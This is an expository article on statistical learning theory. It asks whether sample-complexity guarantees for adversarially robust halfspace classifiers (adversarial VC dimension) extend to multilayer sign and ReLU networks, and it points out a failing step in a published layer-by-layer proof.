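# Do adversarial robustness guarantees for halfspace classifiers carry over to multilayer neural networks?

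## What would it mean for a robustness guarantee to carry over from a halfspace to a network?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as an image, an email or a row of measurements. It is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right label when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Image-recognition networks can have high accuracy on ordinary test images and still fail under noise too faint for a person to notice. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, recounts that small stickers on road signs have caused similar failures in the vision systems of self-driving cars. Engineers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks broke many of them. Some researchers therefore turned to proving guarantees that hold against every permitted change, including those nobody has tried yet.

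Such guarantees are strongest for one of the simplest classifiers, the halfspace, which is a single artificial neuron. A neural network consists of many neurons, so one might hope that guarantees for a single neuron extend to the whole network. Whether they do depends on the guarantee, so we first need some definitions.

### Halfspaces, networks and the adversary

A halfspace classifier takes a list x of d numbers, computes the weighted sum w·x, and outputs the sign of w·x − b. With two inputs, w = (1, 1) and b = 1, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and every point above that line gets the label +1. In d dimensions the boundary is a flat hyperplane. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 learning algorithm, trains this kind of classifier.

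A feedforward neural network arranges neurons in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of outputs from earlier layers and applies a fixed activation function to it. In a sign network, that function is the sign, so every neuron is a halfspace classifier acting on the outputs below it. In a ReLU network, the neuron outputs max{0, z}, and the sign of the network's final output gives the label. Practitioners do not use sign networks because the sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training. Theorists still study them because they are the simplest way to build complicated classifiers out of halfspaces.

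*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates what the extra layers add. Five sign neurons, each defining a line in the plane, feed into an output neuron with all weights equal to 1 and threshold 4. The output is +1 only where all five neurons output +1, so the positive region is a convex polygon with up to five sides. One more layer can join several such polygons into a region that no single line could mark off.

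For each input x, the adversary may replace x with any input in a perturbation set U(x). In an example from *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), x is a medical scan, the label records whether it shows an abnormality, and a standard U(x) contains every image that differs from x by at most ρ in each pixel. If U(x) contains only x, there is no adversary and the problem is ordinary classification.

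The robust error of a classifier h is the probability that a random labelled example (x, y) is one on which the adversary can win:

robust error of h = P[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

Suppose h labels a number +1 when it is above 0, and the adversary can shift any number by up to 0.1. A positive example at 0.3 is safe. A positive example at 0.05 counts as a robust error even though h labels it correctly, because the adversary can move it to −0.05. Robust error therefore includes both the points h mislabels and the correctly labelled points that the adversary can move across the boundary.

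### Learning from examples

The standard theory of learning is the PAC model ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and outputs a classifier. Its error is compared with the lowest error achievable in a class of classifiers, such as all halfspaces in d dimensions or all networks with a given architecture. The parameter ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two errors, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding that gap because of an unlucky sample. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner's error must be within five percentage points of the lowest in the class on at least 99% of training sets. The sample complexity is the smallest m that meets this requirement for every distribution.

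In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the learner must get its error below ε. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such classifier, and the learner must get within ε of the lowest error in the class. Montasser defines robust PAC learning by replacing error with robust error throughout. This makes realizability a stronger assumption. On the number line with a shift of 0.1, some threshold must separate the positives from the negatives and also be far enough from every point that the adversary cannot move any of them across it.

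The obvious learner picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set, which is empirical risk minimisation. Its robust counterpart, robust empirical risk minimisation or RERM, picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Say the training set has negatives at −0.5 and 0, and positives at 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary minimisation can put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.3. RERM with a shift of 0.1 has to put it between 0.1 and 0.2. (For networks, adversarial training is the practical approximation to RERM.)

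RERM always returns a member of the class it searches, which makes it a proper learner. An improper learner may return any classifier with low error. For example, a majority vote over three halfspaces is generally not a halfspace, so a learner that outputs such a vote is improper for halfspaces.

Whether learning is proper or improper can decide whether a problem is tractable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of formulas of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each part is a string of yes/no conditions joined by "and". No polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn these formulas over n variables unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. An improper learner can create a new variable for every triple of conditions, rewrite the formula as one long "and" over those (2n)³ variables, and learn that quickly. However, its sample bound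 grows as n³, while the bound for the original class grows as n.

### Measuring the size of a class

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many different ways the class of halfspaces can label a given set of points, not on the number of classifiers in the class, which is infinite. A class shatters a set of m points if it can produce all 2^m labellings of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

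Rules of the form "+1 above the threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, as it does in both these cases, but a class of sine waves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension v is finite. The agnostic sample complexity is then of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε². In the realizable setting, the ε² in the denominator improves to ε, up to a possible factor of log(1/ε) in the bound Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give.

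The growth function, which gives finer information, is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class produces on m points. Thresholds produce m + 1, so on 20 points they give 21 labellings out of a possible 1,048,576. More generally, Sauer's lemma shows that a class of VC dimension v produces at most (em/v)^v labellings once m exceeds v + 1. The count doubles with each new point up to the VC dimension and grows only polynomially beyond it. Learning from a finite sample is possible because even an infinite class has a modest number of distinct behaviours on the sample, and the chance that any given one looks good in training but does badly afterwards shrinks exponentially in m.

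Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. In the plane, for example, halfspaces can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they can't label any set of four points in all sixteen.

A sign network with |E| weights has VC dimension at most of order |E| log |E|. To prove this, consider m input points. Once the weights in the earlier layers are fixed, each neuron receives at most m distinct input vectors, one for each point. The neuron is a halfspace, so if it has k incoming weights, Sauer's lemma allows it at most (em)^k output patterns on those vectors. The product of these bounds over all neurons is (em)^|E|, so the network can produce at most that many labellings of the m points. If it shatters them, then 2^m ≤ (em)^|E|, and so m ≤ |E| log₂(em). A network with 1,000 weights can therefore shatter at most about 15,300 points. Wolfgang Maass proved a lower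 bound of the same order in 1994.

ReLU networks can have a higher VC dimension than sign networks. For a ReLU network with W weights and biases in L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves an upper bound of order WL log W and a lower bound of order WL log(W/L), which agree for almost any realistic shape of network. Doubling the number of layers while keeping W fixed therefore roughly doubles the VC dimension, whereas for sign networks the order stays the same.

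The lower-bound construction shows where the factor L comes from. The network stores the desired labels as the binary digits of its weights. The first layer selects one stored number, and each later block of layers extracts a few digits and passes on the remainder, so a deeper network can recover more labels from each weight. A sign neuron outputs only one bit, so it cannot pass on a remainder.

All of these figures are baselines for learning without an adversary. A fair test of whether robustness requires extra examples compares that class of networks with and without the adversary. Networks need more examples than halfspaces either way, because they form a larger class.

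### Four things "robustness guarantee" can mean

A **sample-size** guarantee bounds how many examples a learner with unlimited computation needs to get close to the best robust error in the class. This is the guarantee that the VC dimension bears on, and it is easy to read too much into it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learned classifier's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best classifier in the class, and estimation error, which is how much the learned classifier's error exceeds that. More data reduces only the estimation error. A low sample requirement therefore means that the learned classifier's robust error gets close to the lowest in the class with little data, but that lowest error may still be high.

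Even the best achievable robust error can be very high. Suppose half the data is at +0.05 with label +1, half is at −0.05 with label −1, and the adversary can shift points by up to 0.1. A threshold at 0 classifies all the unshifted points correctly. But the adversary can move every point to 0, where any label is wrong for half the data, so every classifier has robust error of at least one half. A learner that ignores its data and always answers +1 has robust error of exactly one half, so it fully meets the agnostic guarantee.

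Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) note in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that enlarging the perturbation set never lowers the best achievable robust error. This does not determine whether a larger set also slows convergence to that error.

**Certification** means proving, for one trained classifier and one input x, that no point of U(x) changes the label. It involves no learning. For the halfspace with boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, the point (1, 1) lies at distance 1/√2, about 0.71, from the boundary, so no shorter move can flip its label, and this is a complete certificate. Cullina and colleagues also separate certification from learning when they set aside earlier work on networks that measured how robust a given classifier is but did not address learnability. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, so a classifier that always answers +1 has a perfect certificate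 at every input even though it is wrong on every negative example.

**Efficient learning.** This requires an algorithm that finds a good robust classifier in polynomial time. A small sample requirement does not guarantee that such an algorithm exists. An illustration, following Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is the class of all classifiers that can be written as 10,000-bit programs. In the realizable setting, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their bound for finite classes gives a sample size of about 69,000, which is not unusual. But the obvious way to use those examples is to try all 2^10,000 programs. Shalev-Shwartz's *IML Lecture 10 Neural Networks* therefore lists optimisation error as a third kind of error for networks, alongside approximation and estimation error.

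**Ordinary training.** A guarantee could carry over in the sense that the networks people train in practice are robust. These networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss on training examples. There are proofs that this procedure succeeds for convex losses, but a network's loss is far from convex. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the method a heuristic in that setting and write that one hopes it will find a reasonable solution. Standard training on unperturbed data might not produce a robust network, even if one exists and some efficient algorithm could find it.

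A halfspace or a network can do well on one of these four counts and badly on another, so we need to ask separately for each whether robustness carries over.

### The question as it stood in 2018

Cullina and colleagues studied sample size using a version of the VC dimension that accounts for the adversary. Each classifier in a class has a robust loss function, which indicates for every possible labelled example whether the adversary can cause an error. These functions make up the robust loss class, and its VC dimension is called the adversarial VC dimension of the original class. It is the largest number of labelled examples for which every pattern of robust successes and failures comes from some classifier in the class. If this dimension is a, RERM needs at most on the order of (a log(a/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

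For halfspaces against a norm-bounded adversary, they found that the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as without an adversary. This closed a question that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had raised earlier that year. They also showed that for other classes and adversaries, the adversarial VC dimension can be smaller than the ordinary one, or larger by any amount. The halfspace result therefore can't be assumed to hold for other classes, and each class needs its own analysis.

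The 2018 paper's closing remarks name two classes to consider next, "piece-wise linear classifiers and neural networks". ReLU networks belong to both, because they compute piecewise linear functions. Sign networks are the most closely related to halfspaces, because each of their units is a halfspace. For the guarantee to carry over in that paper's sense, the adversarial VC dimension of a network class would have to stay near its ordinary value, which is of order |E| log |E| for sign networks and WL log W for ReLU networks.

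The 2018 theorem gives an upper bound on the number of examples that one learner, RERM, needs. If the adversarial VC dimension of networks were large or infinite, the theorem would not give a useful guarantee for them, but this would not show that every learner, proper or improper, needs more data. Cullina and colleagues also acknowledged that their result gives no practical algorithm, because minimising a raw count of errors is hard to do efficiently.

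## Why do halfspaces need no more examples when an adversary is present?

Suppose the adversary has the same reach at every input. The inputs that a halfspace labels +1 and that the adversary cannot push across the boundary then form another halfspace, whose boundary is parallel to the original and further in by the adversary's reach. The same is true for inputs labeled −1. A learner facing the adversary is therefore still choosing among halfspaces, so the number of examples needed should stay about the same. Cullina and colleagues proved a precise version of this in 2018.

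### Corrupted classifiers

The first step is to build the adversary into the classifier. The corrupted version of a classifier h outputs +1 at x if h outputs +1 on all of U(x), −1 if h outputs −1 on all of U(x), and ⊥, meaning "always wrong", if h outputs both labels on U(x). For example, if h is the threshold at 0 on the number line and the adversary can shift x by up to 0.1, the corrupted version outputs −1 below −0.1, +1 above 0.1 and ⊥ in between.

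A labelled example (x, y) is *safe* for h if the corrupted output at x equals y, and *lost* otherwise. A class shatters a set of labelled examples if it produces every pattern of safe and lost on them. Unlike in ordinary learning, whether a set is shattered can depend on its labels, because an input where the output is ⊥ is lost under either label.

A small case shows why the dimension might not change. The rules "+1 above the threshold θ" have VC dimension 1. Suppose there is a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 0.3, again with shifts of up to 0.1. The negative is safe if θ is above 0.1, and the positive is safe if θ is below 0.2. Some thresholds make both safe and others make only one safe, but none makes both unsafe. If the positive example is at 0.15 instead, it is safe only if θ is below 0.05. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1 then make both examples unsafe, and no threshold makes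 both safe. The adversary has replaced one pattern of safe and unsafe examples with another, so three of the four patterns are still possible. Two examples with the same label also give three, so the adversarial VC dimension is 1.

### The distance to the boundary

In more dimensions we need to know how far a point is from the boundary, in whatever norm limits the adversary. Let x be a point with w·x > b. Moving it by z changes the score w·x − b by w·z. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of w·z over all moves z of length at most 1. A move of length r can therefore lower the score by r‖w‖\* and no more, and the shortest move that reaches the boundary has length

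distance = (w·x − b) / ‖w‖\*.

On the other side of the boundary the same expression is negative, and its size is the distance.

Take w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (1, 0.2). The score is 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2. If the adversary is limited by the largest change to any coordinate (the maximum norm), the dual norm of w is the sum of its absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance to the boundary is 1.2/7, about 0.171. The shortest attack lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by that amount. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the Euclidean norm of w is 5, so the Euclidean distance is 1.2/5 = 0.24. An adversary limited to changes of size 0.2 can flip this point's label under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm.

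The gap between the two norms widens with dimension. A halfspace with equal weights on the 784 pixels of a small image is 28 times closer in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm, because the ratio of the two dual norms is √784. (The dual norm also appears in sample bounds for linear classifiers that depend on the size of the weights instead of the dimension.)

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier. We can therefore choose the scale so that ‖w‖\* = 1, which in the maximum-norm example means dividing w and b by 7. The signed distance of x from the boundary is then w·x − b. For a fixed x, this is linear in the d + 1 numbers (w, b), and the rest of the proof relies mainly on this linearity.

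### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers perturbation sets of the form U(x) = x + B, where B is a closed convex set, symmetric about the origin. Every norm ball qualifies. So do some unbounded sets, such as the moves of an adversary who can change one feature by 0.1 and set another to any value at all. Let V_B be the largest linear subspace inside B, which contains the directions in which the adversary has unlimited reach. For halfspaces in d dimensions, Cullina and colleagues proved that

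adversarial VC dimension = d + 1 − dim(V_B).

For a norm ball V_B contains only the origin, and the dimension is d + 1, exactly as without an adversary.

To prove it, measure length so that B consists of the moves of length at most 1. With w normalised, an example (x, y) is safe when y(w·x − b) > 1. (This counts a point as lost if the adversary can bring it exactly onto the boundary. The opposite convention gives the same dimension.)

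Halfplanes do not shatter the four corners of a square in the plane when all four are labelled +1. The signed distance is linear, so its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). That sum is more than 2 if the first two corners are safe and at most 2 if the other two are lost, so no halfplane makes the first pair safe while the second pair is lost.

The general argument does the same for any m examples with m > d + 1:

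1. Write vᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b). As w and b vary, the lists (v₁, …, vₘ) all lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most d + 1.
2. Since m is larger than d + 1, there are numbers u₁, …, uₘ, not all zero, with Σ uᵢvᵢ = 0 for every choice of w and b. Flip all their signs if necessary so that Σ uᵢ ≥ 0. At least one uᵢ is then positive.
3. Suppose some halfspace makes example i safe wherever uᵢ > 0 and loses it everywhere else. Then uᵢ(vᵢ − 1) is positive wherever uᵢ > 0 and at least zero elsewhere, so Σ uᵢ(vᵢ − 1) > 0.
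4. But Σ uᵢ(vᵢ − 1) = Σ uᵢvᵢ − Σ uᵢ = −Σ uᵢ, which is at most 0. No halfspace produces this pattern.

The constant classifiers, which have w = 0 and cannot be normalised, also fail to produce it. Their safety condition is vᵢ > 0, so the same steps would give Σ uᵢvᵢ > 0. The 2018 paper also has a second proof, in the style of Radon's theorem. By that theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The two proofs are closely related because the products uᵢyᵢ are the coefficients of such a split.

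The adversary may also be able to move examples any distance in some directions, which form the subspace V_B. If w is not perpendicular to V_B, the adversary can change the score by any amount and so get every example misclassified. The forbidden pattern contains at least one safe example, so these halfspaces cannot produce it. For the remaining halfspaces, w is perpendicular to V_B, which leaves only d + 1 − dim(V_B) free parameters, and the same argument holds with that value in place of d + 1.

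The lower bound uses d + 1 − dim(V_B) points that ordinary halfspaces with w perpendicular to V_B can shatter. Each point is labelled +1. For each ordinary halfspace, replacing b with b − ‖w‖\* pushes the boundary outward by the adversary's reach. The examples that are safe for the new halfspace are exactly the ones the old halfspace labelled +1. Every ordinary labelling therefore becomes a pattern of safe and lost examples, and the theorem follows.

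If the adversary can move any point anywhere, V_B is the whole space and the adversarial VC dimension drops to 1. A few examples are then enough, but only because "always +1" and "always −1" are the only classifiers that can label an example correctly wherever the adversary moves it.

### From the dimension to the number of examples

In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) removed an extra logarithmic factor from the 2018 bound for RERM. They study strategic classification, where the people being classified change their own features to get the label they want, and they treat the adversarial problem as the case in which everyone wants the wrong label. They prove that if the adversarial VC dimension is a, RERM needs at most C(a + log(1/δ))/ε² examples for some constant C. Ordinary agnostic learning has a bound of the same form. For halfspaces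 under a norm-bounded adversary, a = d + 1, so the two bounds coincide.

Robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning on particular distributions. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) recall in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, in the same year as the halfspace theorem, exhibited distributions where this provably happens. The two results are compatible because the VC bounds describe the worst distribution. Both kinds of learning have the same upper bound for halfspaces, but on an easy distribution ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than that bound, while robust learning needs more than ordinary learning does.

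Ashtiani and colleagues also derive a finite bound by a less exact method. They split the robust error of h into the examples that h mislabels and the margin area, where some point of U(x) gets a different label from x. The corrupted classifier outputs ⊥ on the margin area. If the classes of error regions and margin areas have finite VC dimensions that sum to D, then RERM needs on the order of (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. For a halfspace and a norm ball, the margin area is a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, and slabs have finite VC dimension. This bound is weaker for halfspaces than the exact theorem, but it applies to any class whose margin areas are simple enough. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that most natural classes qualify.

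### Classes that become more complex

Linear classifiers are unusual in that an adversary does not change their VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues give a contrasting example, a class of classifiers on the integer grid in d dimensions. Each classifier labels one grid point +1 and all the others −1. No classifier labels two points +1, so the VC dimension without an adversary is 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1.

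Take d examples, all labelled −1, where the i-th has −1 as its i-th coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Consider the 2^d classifiers whose positive point p has only 0s and 1s as coordinates. The adversary can change each coordinate by at most 1. Moving the i-th example onto p changes its i-th coordinate by 1 if pᵢ = 0 and by 2 if pᵢ = 1, and changes every other coordinate by at most 1. The adversary can therefore cause example i to be misclassified exactly when pᵢ = 0. The 2^d choices of p produce every possible pattern of errors on the d examples, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least d.

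Corruption expands each positive point into a cube three grid points wide. In two dimensions, with examples at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a positive point at (0, 0) loses both examples because its cube contains them. A point at (1, 1) loses neither, and points at (1, 0) and (0, 1) lose one each. Cubes can overlap in many more ways than single points can, but a halfspace expanded in the same way is still a halfspace.

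An adversary can increase the number of examples needed even in one dimension. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs examples on the real line. In its setting, everyone wants the label +1, and a person gets it if some point they can reach has that label. An adversary can make a classifier mislabel a negative example under the same condition, so if the class modified in this way has infinite VC dimension, the adversarial VC dimension is infinite too.

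The simplest version of their construction fixes a number n. For each subset S of {1, …, n}, one classifier labels +1 only the points i + x_S with i in S, where x_S is a small offset that encodes S in its decimal digits. For S = {1, 3}, the offset is 0.101 and the positive points are 1.101 and 3.101. Different subsets have different offsets, so no two classifiers share a positive point and the VC dimension is 1. The negative examples are at 1⅓, 2⅓, …, n + ⅓, and the adversary can move each by up to ⅓. It can therefore move example i anywhere between i and i + ⅔, a range that contains i + x_S but not j + x_S for any other integer j. The adversary can make the classifier for S mislabel example i exactly when i is in S, so all 2^n patterns of errors occur. A more elaborate version produces a single class of VC dimension 1 whose modified version has infinite VC dimension at every positive radius.

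The classes on the real line described above are counterexamples to a conjecture in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) that a learnable class probably stays learnable when a norm limits movement. The paper also notes that linear classes stay linear under strategic movement, while the VC dimension of other classes can rise or fall, and can even fall from infinity to zero. For example, the class of all rules on the line that label every integer +1 and other numbers arbitrarily has infinite VC dimension. But anyone who can move by 1 can reach an integer, so every rule in effect accepts everyone, and the VC dimension falls to zero.

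### One shape at every point

The halfspace theorem also has conditions on the adversary, some much more important than others. Convexity hardly matters, because a halfspace contains a bounded set B exactly when it contains the convex hull of B, so replacing B with its hull changes nothing. Symmetry is not essential either. If the adversary can lower scores further than it can raise them, shifting b compensates for the difference, and the dimension for a bounded B is still d + 1.

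The proof also works when the size of the perturbation set varies from point to point. If the adversary can move xᵢ by up to ρᵢ, always in the same norm, an example is safe when vᵢ > ρᵢ, and Σ uᵢρᵢ replaces Σ uᵢ in the proof. Sundaram and colleagues prove a more general version in which the points differ both in how far they will move and in which label they want, and the dimension is again d + 1 − dim(V_B). Filmus and colleagues describe a case in the plane where the second coordinate of x measures a person's resources and also sets how far that person can move. By the proof above, the adversarial VC dimension in that case is at most 3.

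The perturbation set must have the same shape for every example. Normalising w so that ‖w‖\* = 1 made every distance a linear function, which works only if all the points share one dual norm. If example i has its own set Bᵢ, it is safe when yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) exceeds the largest value of yᵢ(−w)·z over z in Bᵢ. That threshold is a different nonlinear function of w for each example, and no single rescaling of w makes all the thresholds constant.

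Sundaram and colleagues show that if the shape of the adversary's set may vary with x, the adversarial VC dimension of halfplanes is infinite, even when every set is the unit ball of some norm. Two examples illustrate their construction. Both are at the origin and have the label −1. Four points on the unit circle represent the subsets of {1, 2}: the empty set at 0°, {1} at 40°, {2} at 80° and {1, 2} at 120°. The adversary may move example 1 anywhere in G₁, the polygon whose corners are the points for {1} and {1, 2} and their mirror images through the origin. The set for example 2 is G₂, built in the same way from {2} and {1, 2}. The classifiers are four halfplanes, each facing one of the four directions, with its boundary at distance 0.9 from the origin. Example i is lost if Gᵢ extends at least 0.9 in the direction the halfplane faces.

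| Direction of the halfplane | How far G₁ extends | How far G₂ extends | Lost examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (empty set) | 0.77 | 0.50 | none |
| 40° ({1}) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 80° ({2}) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 120° ({1, 2}) | 1.00 | 1.00 | both |

With m examples, choose 2^m points on the circle, one for each subset of the examples, with no two opposite each other. Let Gᵢ be the polygon whose corners are the points for subsets containing i, together with their mirror images. For every subset, some line separates its point from all the other chosen points and all the mirror images. If i is in the subset, that point is a corner of Gᵢ, so Gᵢ crosses the line and example i is lost. Otherwise, every corner of Gᵢ lies on the other side of the line from that point, so the whole polygon does too, and example i is safe. Halfplanes therefore produce all 2^m patterns of lost and safe examples.

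The examples in this construction share one location, but shifting them slightly makes them distinct inputs. These small shifts don't change any outcome, because no corner lies on a line. Repeating the construction for m = 1, 2, 3, … in separate parts of the plane gives a single assignment of sets U(x) for which the dimension is infinite.

The shapes don't have to differ much, either. We can replace each polygon with the convex hull of the polygon and a disc of radius 0.99, and move each line outward until it is more than 0.99 from the origin but still short of the point it cuts off. The disc is then on the near side of every line, so we still get all the patterns. Every perturbation set now lies between a disc of radius 0.99 and a disc of radius 1. The dimension would be 3 if every U(x) were the smaller disc, or if every U(x) were the larger one. We therefore cannot bound the dimension for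 an irregular adversary by enclosing its sets between those of two regular adversaries.

Because the dimension is infinite, RERM can generalize badly. Suppose the data consist of 2m such examples, all equally likely, and the learner sees at most m of them. Some halfplane has no robust errors on the training examples but has a robust error on every other example. RERM may return that halfplane, even though another halfplane labels all the data −1 whatever the adversary does, and so has no robust errors. The obstacle is statistical, not computational. Sundaram and colleagues show that when some halfspace has no robust errors on the training set, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one, even if the norm differs from point to point. A learner with a different rule for choosing among such halfspaces might still do well.

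The construction needs shapes of unlimited complexity, because the polygons for m examples can have 2^m corners. The dimension stays finite if one fixed formula describes all the sets. Filmus and colleagues prove this for formulas built from polynomial inequalities in x and the point the adversary moves it to. Such a formula can describe, for example, a family of ellipses whose axes lengthen and rotate as polynomial functions of x. For halfspaces in d dimensions, their bound is of order d³ log D, where D measures the number and degree of the polynomials. They state the bound for one label, but it carries over to the adversarial VC dimension up to a constant factor, because the positive and negative examples in a shattered set are each shattered separately.

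Inside a network, perturbation sets routinely change shape from one input to the next, even when the adversary has the same pixel budget for every image. A neuron beyond the first layer receives the outputs of the neurons below it, and the set of outputs the adversary can produce varies in shape and size with x. *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same definition of corrupted classifiers for networks. Any proof that applies the halfspace theorem to one neuron at a time has to deal with these changing sets.

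## Can the halfspace result be applied to a network one neuron at a time?

The ordinary bound of order |E| log |E| for sign networks comes from multiplying the growth functions of the neurons. This works because the outputs of the earlier neurons on m points fix the inputs to the next neuron. Baum and Haussler (1989) used this argument in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* to show that a network with N neurons and W weights, including thresholds, has VC dimension at most 2W log₂(eN). They suggest that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs about W/ε examples to reach error ε, or about ten times as many examples as weights for 90% accuracy.

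An adversary does not change the VC dimension of a halfspace classifier if the set of points it can reach has the same shape around every input. In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019), Zetong Qi and T.J. Wilder combined this result with the bound for sign networks, which consist of halfspaces, and concluded that the adversary does not change that bound either. Most of their proof is sound, but one step fails.

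### The proof

The proof has five steps:

1. A sign network is a composition of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons that read the same input. Every neuron is a halfspace.
2. Growth functions multiply under composition. Suppose a class F₁ can produce at most τ₁(m) different lists of outputs on m inputs, and F₂ at most τ₂(m). Once F₁ has produced its list, F₂ has m fixed inputs to work on, so the two together can produce at most τ₁(m)·τ₂(m) lists.
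3. Growth functions also multiply across the neurons of one layer, because the layer's output is the list of its neurons' outputs.
4. The adversary can change only the input to the network, so it corrupts only the first layer. By the halfspace theorem, a corrupted neuron has the same dimension as an ordinary one. Every neuron in the network therefore keeps a dimension equal to its number of incoming weights, counting the threshold as a weight.
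5. The product over all neurons is then at most (em)^|E|, just as for an ordinary network, so the adversarial VC dimension is at most of order |E| log |E|.

The rules in steps 2 and 3 are standard for ordinary networks. *Deep Networks (take 1)* (Livni, 2017) includes them as exercises in its derivation of the ordinary bound.

Qi and Wilder also suggest that trained networks are so easy to attack in practice because they overfit, as their training sets may be much smaller than the sample complexity. This explanation would be incomplete even if the theorem held. If the bounds are the same with and without an adversary, a training set too small to meet one bound also fails to meet the other, yet the same networks often do well on unperturbed test images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that these parameter-counting bounds are informative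 only when there are at least about as many examples as weights. Many networks in use have far more weights than examples and still generalise on natural data.

### Corrupted neurons have three outputs

The derivations from here to the end of the discussion of certified error do not come from the published papers, so they include every step.

Step 4 needs a small correction because the halfspace theorem is about patterns of safe and lost on labelled examples. The composition rule instead needs the number of ways a corrupted neuron can assign the values +1, −1 and ⊥ to m unlabelled inputs.

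To get this count, we list each of the m inputs twice, once with each label. The corrupted neuron outputs +1 at x if (x, +1) is safe, −1 if (x, −1) is safe, and ⊥ if both are lost, so the pattern of safe and lost on these 2m labelled points determines all m outputs. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (2em/(d + 1))^(d+1) such patterns for a neuron with d inputs, once 2m is large enough.

Thresholds on the line show the difference. On 20 points, the rules "+1 above θ" produce 21 ordinary labellings. If an adversary can shift each point by r, the corrupted output at xᵢ changes when θ passes xᵢ − r and again when θ passes xᵢ + r. The pattern can therefore change at up to 40 values of θ, which gives up to 41 patterns. In general, the repair introduces at most a factor of 2 for each first-layer weight, and the final bound remains of order |E| log |E|.

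### The step that fails

The composition rule also requires that the outputs of the corrupted first layer determine the output of the corrupted network. They do not.

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons with outputs u₁ and u₂, and an output neuron sign(u₁ + u₂ + 1), where sign(0) = +1. The network outputs −1 only when both hidden neurons output −1. The adversary can move the example x = 0 anywhere in U(0) = [−1, 1]. We compare two choices for the hidden layer: an opposed pair, sign(x) and sign(−x), and a matching pair, in which both neurons are sign(x).

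| Where the adversary moves x | Opposed pair | Network output | Matching pair | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | (−1, +1) | +1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| exactly 0 | (+1, +1) | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| above 0 | (+1, −1) | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 |

In both networks the adversary can flip each hidden neuron, so the corrupted hidden vector at 0 is (⊥, ⊥). With the opposed pair, however, the network outputs +1 whatever the adversary does, and its corrupted output is +1. With the matching pair the adversary can get either label, so the corrupted output is ⊥. The output neuron is the same in both cases. No rule that takes only (⊥, ⊥) as its input can give the right answer for both networks. (Qi and Wilder use the convention sign(0) = −1. The example works under that convention if the opposed pair is sign(x + ½) and sign(½ − x).)

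The same failure occurs when the two hidden neurons are distinct. Let them be sign(x − a) and sign(−x), with a somewhere between −½ and ½. If a is negative, both neurons output +1 between a and 0, they disagree elsewhere, and the network always outputs +1. If a is positive, both output −1 between 0 and a, and an adversary who moves x into that gap gets the label −1. The adversary can therefore cause an error on the example (0, +1) only when a is positive, but the corrupted hidden vector is (⊥, ⊥) in both cases. Counting corrupted hidden patterns thus gives one pattern, although the network has two.

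The undercount can be exponential. Suppose m examples lie at 3, 6, 9, …, 3m, all labelled +1, with the same adversary. For the example at xⱼ, the network has two hidden neurons, sign(x − xⱼ − aⱼ) and sign(xⱼ − x), with aⱼ between −½ and ½. Far from xⱼ, their outputs cancel. The output neuron takes the sign of 1 plus the sum of all 2m hidden outputs, so near xⱼ only the j-th pair affects the result. Example j is safe if aⱼ is negative and lost if aⱼ is positive. The learner can choose each aⱼ separately, so all 2^m patterns of safe and lost examples are possible. But the corrupted hidden vectors at the m examples are the same for all these choices, so the product rule would allow only one pattern for this family of networks.

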